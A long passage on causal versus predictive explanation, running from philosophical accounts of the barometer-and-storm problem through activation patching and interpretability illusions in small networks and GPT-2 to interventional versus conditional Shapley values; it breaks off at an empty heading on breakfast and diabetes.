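The second condition makes explanations depend heavily on the listener. In one of Gärdenfors's examples, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working in asbestos manufacturing for many years. A close friend who knows about his job but not the danger needs to hear that 70% of asbestos workers develop lung cancer (the example's figure). Someone who already knows the statistic but doesn't know Johansson needs to hear about his job.

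Here is how the barometer fares, with invented figures for 1,000 days.

| Pressure and barometer | Days with a storm | Days without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, barometer falls | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Low pressure, barometer steady | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Normal pressure, barometer falls | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Normal pressure, barometer steady | 0 | 780 | 780 |

Someone caught in a storm hasn't seen the barometer and doesn't know the pressure. If they set aside their knowledge of the storm, its probability is 100 in 1,000, or 0.1. The barometer fell on 200 days and a storm came on 90 of them, so learning that it fell raises the probability to 0.45. The barometer therefore explains the storm. Learning that the pressure was low raises the probability to 0.5, so low pressure is only a slightly better explanation.

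Gärdenfors measured the power of an explanation by the difference between the two probabilities. Chajewska and Halpern prefer the ratio, because a rise from 0.000001 to 0.01 impresses people far more than a rise from 0.500001 to 0.51. By the ratio, low pressure scores 5 and the barometer 4.5. As with the postcode and the rejections, the support also runs the other way, since the storm raises the probability of a falling barometer from 0.2 to 0.9, which is also a ratio of 4.5. The ratio is always the same in both directions, so we cannot use it to distinguish a cause from an effect.

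The table does suggest that the barometer plays no part in causing storms. On low-pressure days, a storm is exactly as likely when the barometer falls as when it stays steady, so someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the chance of a storm from the barometer. But Gärdenfors's conditions don't cover the case where the person already knows the pressure.

### Chajewska and Halpern's alternative

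The barometer is only one of several problems that Chajewska and Halpern found. Gärdenfors's second condition stops the storm from explaining itself, but it allows the explanation "there was a storm and a tossed coin landed heads", which has the highest possible power because it makes the storm certain. Adding irrelevant details to a good explanation also doesn't lower its score. Low pressure together with a falling barometer scores 5, the same as low pressure alone. A very rare disease counts as just as good an explanation of a symptom as a common one if both make the symptom equally likely.

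Gärdenfors knew that on his definition a symptom can explain a disease. He accepted this as an explanation, though not a causal one, and defined causal explanations separately. Chajewska and Halpern reply that a symptom doesn't explain a disease in any sense, and that all explanations are causal.

Chajewska and Halpern therefore build causes into the definition of an explanation. A person may be unsure how the world works as well as what has happened in it. For example, they may not know whether smoking causes cancer or whether a gene makes people susceptible to both smoking and cancer. So the person assigns probabilities both to particular facts and to causal structures, drawn as networks of arrows. An explanation of E consists of part of a causal structure and the values of some variables that come before E in that structure. The explanation can omit the structure if the listener already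 knows it. As before, the explanation must tell the listener something they didn't already know.

The barometer now fails because no arrow leads from it to the storm. Chajewska and Halpern concede that it would pass only for someone who thought barometers affect the weather. A storm plus a coin toss fails too, since a storm doesn't come before itself. They also suggest that Gärdenfors's asbestos example was persuasive only because readers assumed asbestos causes cancer. If someone uses the same figure and says that a storm follows 70% of falls in the barometer, nobody takes that as an explanation of the storm.

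Chajewska and Halpern compare explanations by two numbers, the explanatory power and the probability of the explanation before the event. They use a bag of 100 coins to argue that the two should be kept separate. Ninety-nine of the coins land heads nine times in ten, and one lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets tails. The probability that the coin is one of the 99 is still about 0.92. Judea Pearl's 1988 approach, which looks for the most probable state of the world given the evidence, would therefore pick a heads-biased coin as the best explanation. But a heads-biased coin makes tails slightly less likely than it was before the draw, so it explains the result poorly even though it is probably the coin that was drawn. The tails-biased coin would explain the result very well, but it was unlikely to be drawn. Chajewska and Halpern's ordering ranks neither explanation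 above the other, and the user has to decide which number matters more. The ordering does rule out details that add no explanatory power. For example, it ranks low pressure alone above low pressure with a falling barometer, because the two have equal power and low pressure alone is more probable.

In their later *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl keep Gärdenfors's view that an explanation is relative to what someone knows, but they define it in terms of causal models and actual causes. The requirement that an explanation tell the listener something new has long drawn complaints. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) criticises it because explanations often cite events the listener already knows about. That dispute is about what is worth telling someone, and it doesn't support treating the barometer as an explanation of the storm, because the barometer isn't a cause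 of the storm whether or not the listener has looked at it.

### Forward inferences and indispensable laws

Andreas and Günther took another route. They tried to exclude barometers without mentioning causes, by restricting the inferences that a person may use after suspending both beliefs. In *Causation in terms of production* (2019), they define C as a cause of E, relative to a person's beliefs, when four conditions hold:

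1. The person believes that C and E both occurred.
2. C came before E.
3. After suspending both beliefs, the person can infer E from C by an argument of a restricted kind.
4. They cannot infer E in the same way from the absence of C.

The second condition rules out thunder as a cause of lightning, because the lightning comes first. The fourth covers cases like a railway switch that sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left, when the two tracks rejoin before the station. The train arrives either way, so flipping the switch doesn't cause its arrival.

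Neither of these conditions excludes the barometer, which falls before the storm. The work has to come from the restrictions in the third. One of them is that no step of the argument may lead from an event to an earlier event. This blocks the route that goes back from the barometer to the low pressure and then forward to the storm. (Another restriction, which deals with backup causes, is that the argument may not make assumptions that conflict with the person's remaining beliefs.)

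But a person who holds the rule "when the barometer falls, a storm follows" can infer the storm directly from the barometer, reasoning forwards in time without going back to the pressure. Andreas and Günther noticed this and required the argument to use only non-redundant generalisations, meaning ones that don't already follow from the person's other beliefs. Andreas developed the idea in *Explanatory Conditionals* (2019), an attempt to turn the Ramsey-style test into a full account of causal explanation for deterministic cases.

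The idea behind the requirement goes back to Ramsey, who suggested that the laws of nature are the axioms people would choose if they knew everything and wanted to organise it as simply as possible. David Lewis later developed this into the "best system" account, in which laws are the regularities that belong to whichever system best combines simplicity and informativeness. A rule about barometers adds nothing to a system that already covers air pressure and how barometers work, so it is not one of the laws that explain.

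This works only if the person describes the situation in enough detail. Suppose they hold just three rules: the barometer falls when and only when the pressure is low, low pressure brings a storm, and a falling barometer means a storm. Given the first rule, the second and third each follow from the other. Both are therefore redundant, and on this list neither the pressure nor the barometer explains the storm.

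Andreas and Günther's remedy is to replace such short rules with general laws and, ideally, some science. The barometer rule follows from laws about air pressure, but nobody could derive those laws from the rule, because they also apply over oceans where there are no barometers. Only the barometer rule is therefore redundant in the fuller description.

A sailor who has never heard of air pressure, by contrast, has only one relevant belief, that storms follow when the barometer falls. Nothing else on the sailor's list implies this rule, so it isn't redundant, and the barometer passes all four conditions. Andreas and Günther accept that some states of belief are too simple for recognising causes, and they advise people to prefer the more detailed description. That advice is reasonable, but it means the test gives the right result only for someone who already knows about the common cause.

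### Whether the revised account is a causal one

The added conditions refer to the order of events in time and to how a person's generalisations depend on each other, not to causes or interventions. In that sense the account remains inferential. *Hypothetical Interventions and Belief Changes* (2019), a similar project, uses a Ramsey-style test to cover explanations where no intervention is possible.

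The revised account, though, is meant to give the same verdicts as our judgements about causes, so being able to infer the output from a feature is no longer enough. This version of the Ramsey-style test therefore can't be used to show that a merely predictive feature explains an output, at least once the person applying it knows what else is going on.

The account may still rely on causal knowledge. In Andreas and Günther's simplest examples, each rule on the list corresponds to an arrow in a causal diagram, so whoever writes the list has already judged what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in January 2026, reports a related result. Andreas and Günther showed in 2024 that a leading regularity theory, by Michael Baumgartner, can either define causation without presupposing it or apply to the standard test cases, but not both. Their own regularity theory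 has the same problem.

They now call their main theory "epochetic", from the Greek word for suspending judgement. Their book *From Reasons to Causes* is due from Cambridge University Press on 30 November 2026. According to the publisher's description, a person who suspends judgement on both a cause and its effect must then be able to infer the effect from the cause, by steps that each genuinely depend on the cause. The publisher also promises a solution to spurious causes such as the barometer, and a theory in the spirit of David Hume that reduces causation to something else. If the solution works for the standard examples without relying on causal knowledge, it would answer the most serious doubt about the approach.

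The 2025 chapter *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* argues mainly against theories that define a cause by what would have happened without it. In one example, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and escapes unhurt. Lewis's theory traces causes through chains in which each event depends on the one before. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had stayed put, and would have been hit if she hadn't ducked. So on Lewis's theory the loose boulder caused her to remain unhurt, which seems absurd. The example is a good objection to Lewis's use of chains, but it doesn't count against the modest claim that the barometer fails to explain the storm because changing the barometer would leave the storm as it was.

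In *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025), a reply in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Sander Beckers argues that under a definition Andreas and Günther published in 2021, one event can cause another even when no causal path leads from the first to the second. Beckers blames their unusual definition of a causal model and thinks the problem can't be fixed. The reply addresses their "difference-making" definition, not the epochetic one, so it doesn't refute the theory in the book.

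### Explanations without causes

If every explanation is causal, as Chajewska and Halpern hold, the falling barometer can't explain the storm. Andreas and Günther leave open whether every explanation is causal, and there are good candidates for non-causal explanations. Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, argues that a law of nature can explain why something is so without causing it. In one of his best-known examples, a parent tries to share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children and fails. The explanation is that 23 isn't divisible by three, and a fact about numbers doesn't cause anything.

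The strawberry example shows that an explanation without a cause must do more than predict reliably. This counts against defending the barometer as such an explanation, much as Gärdenfors defended the symptom. A neighbour who has watched the parent fail with 23 strawberries on ten occasions can confidently predict the eleventh failure without knowing why it happens. The basic Ramsey-style test doesn't separate the neighbour's generalisation from the arithmetic, since "this parent always fails with 23" restores the belief in the failure just as well. But the arithmetic rules out every possible way of handing out the strawberries and implies that a 24th strawberry would have solved the problem.

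Pure mathematics has the same contrast. The sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square. For example, 1 + 3 is 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 is 9. If a computer checked the first billion cases, anyone who saw the results would confidently expect the next case to hold, but they wouldn't learn why. The reason can be seen by arranging 16 dots in a four-by-four square. The next odd number is 9, which is enough to add four dots along one side, four along the adjacent side and one in the corner between them. This makes a five-by-five square, and the same step works for a square of any size.

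## A small network taken apart: explaining by intervention

We can change one part of a neural network and run it again, which we can't do with something like the air pressure in yesterday's storm. If the network has only about a dozen units, we can even check every case by hand.

### Are the two pairs alike?

Geiger and colleagues discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, which they are if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. For example, a pair of diamonds is like a pair of smiling faces, and a diamond with a square is like a smiling face with a frowning one. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children succeed with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not shown that they can do the task.

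The obvious algorithm has three steps. It first compares the objects in the first pair and records the result as B1, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. It then does the same for the second pair and records B2. Finally, it answers "alike" if B1 equals B2.

Geiger and colleagues also give a network that does the task, with weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, each of which is 0 or 1 in the examples below. The four units in the first layer compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, and replace any negative result with zero. The sum of units 1 and 2, p, is therefore the size of the difference between x1 and x2. The sum of units 3 and 4, q, is the size of the difference between x3 and x4.

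The second layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q, again replacing negative values with zero. The output unit adds the first two of these values and subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two. It also replaces a negative result with zero. The network's answer is "alike" if the output is zero.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
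| Differ | Match | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | Not alike |
| Match | Differ | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | Not alike |
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98, so 0 | Alike |

### What would have been different

By Woodward's criterion, a part of this network helps explain an answer if changing that part would have changed the answer. Geiger and colleagues add that knowing this gives people some control over the outcome, at least in principle.

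Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the network answers "not alike". Unit 1 has the value 1. Setting it to 0 would have made p 0 and the answer "alike", so unit 1 helps explain the answer. Unit 4 has the value 0, and setting it to 1 would also have produced "alike", so it helps explain the answer too. Setting unit 2 to 1 would not have changed the answer, since the first pair already differed.

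The criterion can distinguish two parts that predict an answer equally well. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that always gives the right answer but works differently. D1 compares the first pair of inputs, but no other part of the circuit uses the result. D2 computes the whole answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D2.

D1 always has the same value as B1 in the three-step algorithm. If the second pair matches in most trials, both B1 and D1 predict the answer well, because in those trials the pairs are alike exactly when the first pair matches. Overwriting B1 changes the algorithm's answer, so B1 is a causal feature, but overwriting D1 has no effect on the second circuit, so D1 is only predictive.

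Andreas and Günther did not apply their Ramsey-style test to circuits, but one can extend it to this case. An observer might know that the second pair matches and believe that, in that case, the circuit answers "alike" whenever D1 is 1. If the observer suspends belief about D1's value and the answer, then supposes that D1 is 1, the observer can infer the answer. By this test, D1 explains the answer for this observer, although no wire connects the two.

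### Copying a state from one run to another

When a researcher overwrites a unit with an arbitrary number, the network may end up in a state that no input would produce. An *interchange intervention* reduces this risk by taking the new value from another run. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, then runs the base input again with some of the internal values replaced by those from the source run. People who study language models usually call this activation patching.

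The swap tests whether the copied units, 1 and 2, together carry B1. If they do, the output after the swap should match the algorithm's output when B1 comes from the source and B2 from the base.

In one test, the base input is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source input is 0, 0, 1, 0. The network answers "not alike" to both. In the source run, units 1 and 2 are both 0. Copying these values into the base run changes p to 0 and leaves q at 0, so the answer becomes "alike". The algorithm predicts this change, because both comparisons now result in a match. The swap can't simply have carried over the source's answer, because that answer was "not alike".

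*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a score for such tests, *interchange intervention accuracy*, as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source inputs. Copying units 1 and 2 together gives the predicted output for all 256, a score of 100%.

Copying unit 1 alone gives the predicted output in 176 of the 256 cases, or 69%. It can fail, for example, when the source's first pair is 0, 1, because unit 2 carries the difference and unit 1 is zero. The total is only 48 more than the 128 matches, or 50%, that result from copying nothing, because the base and source often match on whether the first pair differs.

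The score also depends on which swaps the researcher tries. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory behind the score does not specify which ones to use. Copying unit 1 alone would score 64 out of 64 if every source had 1, 0 as its first pair, but only 16 out of 64 if every source had 0, 1. If the base and source were always the same input, the score would be the network's ordinary accuracy.

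In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers could not match B1 and B2 to separate groups of units in a network that had learned the task from examples. They found the algorithm only after allowing each variable to correspond to a direction, a weighted mixture of many units. To find these directions, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until copying the network's state along it gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

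### The case for requiring causes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write causes into the definition of a research field. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as belonging to the field only if it meets four conditions:

- It is *model-level*. It concerns the neural network itself, and not the larger product around it, with its prompts and tools.
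- It is *ontic*. It refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to useful fictions that help people predict it.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*. It follows the process from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*. Some possible result would count against it, as a single failed swap would count against the claim that units 1 and 2 carry B1.

The third condition is the main one that rules out features that only predict the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with an older view, on which X explains Y whenever P(Y | X) differs from P(Y). On that view, the postcode would explain the loan model's rejections.

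They also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's as well. The three-step algorithm is behaviourally faithful to both of Geiger and colleagues' circuits, but on the most natural reading it is explanatorily faithful only to the first.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on what its audience already understands and wants to do. This brings back some of the relativity of the Ramsey-style account. But the audience only affects which causal explanation is best, and D1 isn't a cause for any audience.

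Joshi and colleagues argue that every claim about a model's internal workings should state exactly what quantity it concerns, which interventions would measure it, and which rival explanations the evidence can't rule out. Their main reason is that findings that hold in one setting often fail in another, and these failures are hard to predict without a precise causal claim. For example, after researchers edit a fact stored in a model, the old answer may return when someone rephrases the question.

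Their pilot study measured how often published claims go beyond the evidence. For example, researchers may show that copying a state changes the output and then say they have found "the circuit" for a behaviour, which suggests that there is only one. Of the 185 claims that received a score, 99 (53.5%) used language at a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy than their methods supported. For 23 of those 99, the gap was two levels. The average rate was higher in papers on circuits (64%) than in applied papers (35%), while claims in abstracts were no worse than claims elsewhere.

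The study has several weaknesses, most of which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the claims under human supervision. When seven language models labelled all the claims independently, their agreement on how strong the wording was scored 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 16% needed corrections, mostly about where a claim appeared. The scoring also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes".

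The choice of verbs also matters, because the study puts "encodes" at the highest, counterfactual level. When Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 claims whose gap depended only on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47%. The study measures how a reader might interpret the papers, not whether their findings are correct. It also doesn't independently support the causal account, because its scoring rules already assume a causal reading of the verbs.

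### Parts with backups

The most common intervention is ablation, which means removing a part or setting it to a neutral value. Suppose we add a second copy of units 1 and 2 to the small network, and let the next layer use whichever copy gives the larger value of p. Ablating either the original units or the copy alone now leaves every answer unchanged. Someone who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither does anything, even though together they are the network's only source of information about the first pair.

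Large language models have a version of this problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by McGrath and colleagues that some parts start working only when another part is ablated. These backup parts hide the effect of the ablation.

The Ramsey-style test handles duplicates better, if we again extend it to networks. An observer who believes that either copy is enough to raise p can suspend the beliefs that one copy was active and that p was high, along with any others that imply them. Supposing that this copy was active then restores the belief that p was high. The same is true of the other copy, so both count, like the match and the lightning in the forest fire. The test also sensibly excludes a backup that stayed inactive, because the observer doesn't believe it was active.

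But duplicates are more of a problem for one-at-a-time ablation than for the causal account. Woodward's criterion asks whether a change would make a difference under suitable background conditions, and a researcher can create these by silencing the copy first. Ablating the original then changes the answers. Joshi and colleagues likewise warn that showing a part is sufficient for an effect doesn't show it is necessary, and endorse testing both. In the network with duplicates, silencing both copies and then restoring either one brings back the right answers, so either copy is sufficient, although neither is necessary.

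Nobody knows beforehand which parts can compensate for each other, and a language model has too many combinations of parts to test them all. Just twenty parts have more than a million combinations, and language models have far more parts than that.

Ablation can also miss a part because the test inputs never require it. In the original network, setting the third and fourth units of the second layer to zero changes none of the 16 answers. They matter when the inputs can take other values. With inputs 3, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so p is 3 and q is 1. The intact network correctly answers "alike", since 2 − 0.99 × 4 is negative. Without those two units, the output would be 2 and the answer would be wrong.

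### Many explanations for one network

A successful intervention may also fit several incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could examine every possible circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

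They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes a very simple function.

This is arguably a weak test, because a circuit running alone only has to produce the right outputs. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions gave the predicted result every time. They found 159, with at least one for each algorithm. Some of these may be harmless, since a network can hold the same value in successive layers, and either location is then correct. The fact that both algorithms passed is harder to dismiss,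 because they are conflicting accounts of the steps the network takes.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of successful placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which have to do many things. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

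One response they consider is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the model. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out either. They are more hopeful about stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't show which is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet does. The evidence always leaves more than one possible explanation, and a new kind of intervention may rule some out.

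I think these results are strong evidence against any claim to have found *the* algorithm in a network, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a particular feature makes a difference. Setting unit 1 to 0 changes the answers to 1, 0, 1, 1 however we describe the rest of the computation.

The problem gets worse if researchers may redescribe a network however they like. In the earlier circuit, where nothing reads D1, we could define B1 as the value of D1, and B2 as whether D1 equals D2. Both then have the right value for every input. To "set B1 to 1", we hold D1 at 1 and rewire D2 so that it compares only the second pair. The circuit then gives the same output as the three-step algorithm, even though D1 still has no effect on that output.

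Geiger and colleagues report a much more general result that Sutter and others published in 2025. If there are no limits on redescription, any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, provided the network meets a few mild conditions, such as being large enough. Sutter and colleagues proved that suitable redescriptions exist, but found them very hard to produce in practice.

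Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the network implements all these algorithms, since each redescription shows how to control its output. But they think not all of them are good explanations. We usually want an explanation to help us predict how a system will behave in cases we haven't tested. If a child uses the three-step algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces, we can expect the child to also manage arrows pointing up and down. A contrived redescription that fits only the original inputs gives us no reason to expect success on new ones. One remedy is to allow only simple redescriptions, such as the directions that researchers used for the trained network.

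This reply restores an important but limited role for prediction. Predicting new cases helps us choose among explanations, but only among those that have already passed an intervention test.

### Interventions that open a new path

Sometimes an intervention changes the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. It takes an input x and computes three hidden values: x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals x. The input reaches the output only through the third value. The first has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

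Now take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The hidden values are 1, 0, 1 in the base run and 5, 0, 5 in the source run. If we copy only the third value across, the output becomes 5, as it should. But suppose we instead copy the state along a direction that mixes the first and second values equally. The two runs differ along this direction only because their first values differ. The copy adds half that difference, 2, to each of the first two values, so the hidden values become 3, 2, 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5.

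This direction combines a value that merely correlates with the input and a value that can affect the output but normally doesn't vary. The intervention itself connects the two, so someone who saw only the output would wrongly think that the direction carries the input through the network. Explaining by intervention can therefore lead to a mistake similar to taking a predictive feature for a causal one.

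Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands milk to someone, and the model should supply the name "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the order of the names. They searched one component that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and the model's main channel between layers.

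| What they copied | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Share of answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state of the component | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the component | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the main channel | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

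If the model uses a direction, removing the part of it that can't affect the output should make little difference. This was true in the main channel, but in the component the removal eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the component's direction was an illusion of the kind they had constructed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to that test. They applied it to the number-copying network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine route. After they removed the part that can't affect the output, the swap from 1 to 5 gave only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects even the right answer. Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% too weak to show any structure in GPT-2, which gets 91.6% of these sentences right. More broadly, they see such effects as facts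 about how the network represents things, not as illusions.

The first objection seems correct. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between the routes in their small example is artificial, because a different choice of axes would swap the routes' roles. The second is less convincing. Several components often contribute to one answer, so a direction could matter without changing many answers by itself. The reply also doesn't explain why, in the first two rows of the table, one direction has a large effect when copying the whole state, which includes that direction, has almost none.

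*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how copying one direction of a state can have a larger effect than copying the whole state. If one divides a state into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each direction add up, at least approximately, to the effect of copying the whole. One direction can therefore have the larger effect only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

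The number-copying network shows how such effects cancel. Copying the whole hidden state from the run on 5 into the run on 1 raises the output by 4. The third value and the misleading direction each contribute +4, and the remaining direction, which mixes the first value with the negative of the second, contributes −4. The misleading and remaining directions normally cancel out, but the misleading swap changes the output because it copies only the misleading direction.

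Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search often selects directions that have a larger effect than the whole state. In one test with film reviews, copying a learned direction just before a small model's output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Directions are usually trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours large effects whether or not the model normally produces them. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

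They recommend comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, because copying the whole state involves no training and only passes on what the network computed there. This useful check would have raised doubts about the component in GPT-2. But it would not have caught the misleading direction in the number-copying network, because that direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, +4.

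## Two correlated inputs and the COMPAS scores: credit for a feature the model does not use

Anyone who can run a model can change one of its inputs and see whether the output changes, without inspecting the model's internals. Some widely used methods of explaining outputs still give credit to inputs that the model ignores, which can happen when inputs are correlated.

Suppose a model receives two inputs, x1 and x2. Each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the two agree in 90% of cases. The model's output, y, copies x1. Someone who knows only x2 can predict y nine times in ten, but changing x2 never changes y. In a case where both inputs are 1, how much of the output does each explain?

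### Dividing the credit

The usual way to answer such questions is with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and they divide the difference between the model's output in this case, 1, and its average output, 0.5. That difference is 0.5.

To work out the shares, imagine learning the inputs one at a time. Each new input may change the output one expects, and that change is the input's contribution. Contributions depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

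φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, together with i) − v(inputs before i)]

Here v is the expected output when only the listed inputs are known. Calculating it requires filling in the unknown inputs, and there are two main ways to do this.

- *Conditioning* uses the known inputs as evidence about the unknown ones. If x2 is 1, then x1 is probably 1 too.
- *Intervention* sets the known inputs to their values and draws the unknown ones from their usual distribution, as if someone had typed in x2 without looking at x1.

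| What is known | Expected output, by conditioning | Expected output, by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. There are two possible orders, so each share is the average of two numbers.

| Order | x1, by conditioning | x2, by conditioning | x1, by intervention | x2, by intervention |
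|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x2 first | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

Conditioning therefore assigns two fifths of the credit to x2, which cannot affect the output. If x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the same calculation assigns 0.70 to x1 and −0.20 to x2, as though x2 had lowered the output.

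Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked through the extreme case, in which x1 and x2 always agree. Conditioning then gives each input 0.25. With a third input that always agreed with them, each would get about 0.17. Adding features that the model doesn't use can therefore shrink the credit given to the one it does use.

### True to the model or true to the data

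The dispute over the two methods began with SHAP, a popular software package for calculating Shapley values. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined the values by conditioning in 2017. Because conditioning is hard to calculate, they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to intervening. Other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that these changes made SHAP worse, because the approximation was already the right quantity to calculate.

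They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the values entered into the program. We may not know how the real features influence each other, but the entered values certainly cause the program's output, and anyone can set them one at a time. This is the same distinction as between where an applicant lives and the postcode on the form.

Janzing and colleagues' experiments are less persuasive than their argument. They used linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and found that the interventional method came closer to each input's correct contribution. But they defined the correct contribution as the input's weight times the input's distance from its average, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional Shapley value. The experiments therefore show that software can calculate this quantity accurately, but they are not evidence that it is the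 right quantity to calculate.

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that each method suits a different purpose. They illustrated this with health records from 25,535 Americans. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict whether a person would die within five years. It didn't use body mass index. Intervention gave that feature no credit, while conditioning gave it some and left less for the other features.

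In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They let imaginary applicants replace up to ten of their features with average values, starting with those that had the largest Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the applicants followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. This is almost bound to happen, because some applicants who follow the conditional ranking change features that have little effect on the model's output.

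Conditioning did better in a search for genes. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They trained a model designed to use only a few genes. When several genes are correlated, such a model may use one and leave out the rest, including some that affect the response. Conditioning also credits the genes left out, so its ranking recovered more of the 40. But Chen and colleagues did about as well by intervening on a different kind of linear model, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, whereas part of the calculation for conditioning took six hours.

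The gene search doesn't really conflict with the loan example, because the two explain different things. The gene researcher wants to know what determines the drug response and uses the model only as a tool. Chen and colleagues themselves say that being true to the model is best for most work on explaining AI.

When two inputs, x1 and x2, always agree, conditioning does not show which of them a model uses. One model copies x1, another copies x2, and a third outputs their average. All three give the same output in every case that occurs, and conditioning gives each input 0.25 in all three. Intervention gives x1 the whole 0.5 in the first model, gives x2 the whole 0.5 in the second, and gives each input 0.25 in the third.

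The main objection to intervention is that it tests models on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet they still count toward the average. This is a good reason to distrust some interventional values, but not to give credit to x2, which has no effect on the output in any case, possible or impossible.

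Researchers had not settled the choice between intervention and conditioning by 2026. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy" and compares both methods on tasks built from US census data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends intervention for models that use few features and conditioning for models with highly correlated inputs. It also states that conditioning credits only features relevant to the model's behaviour, but the body mass index example contradicts this.

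### Breakfast and diabetes

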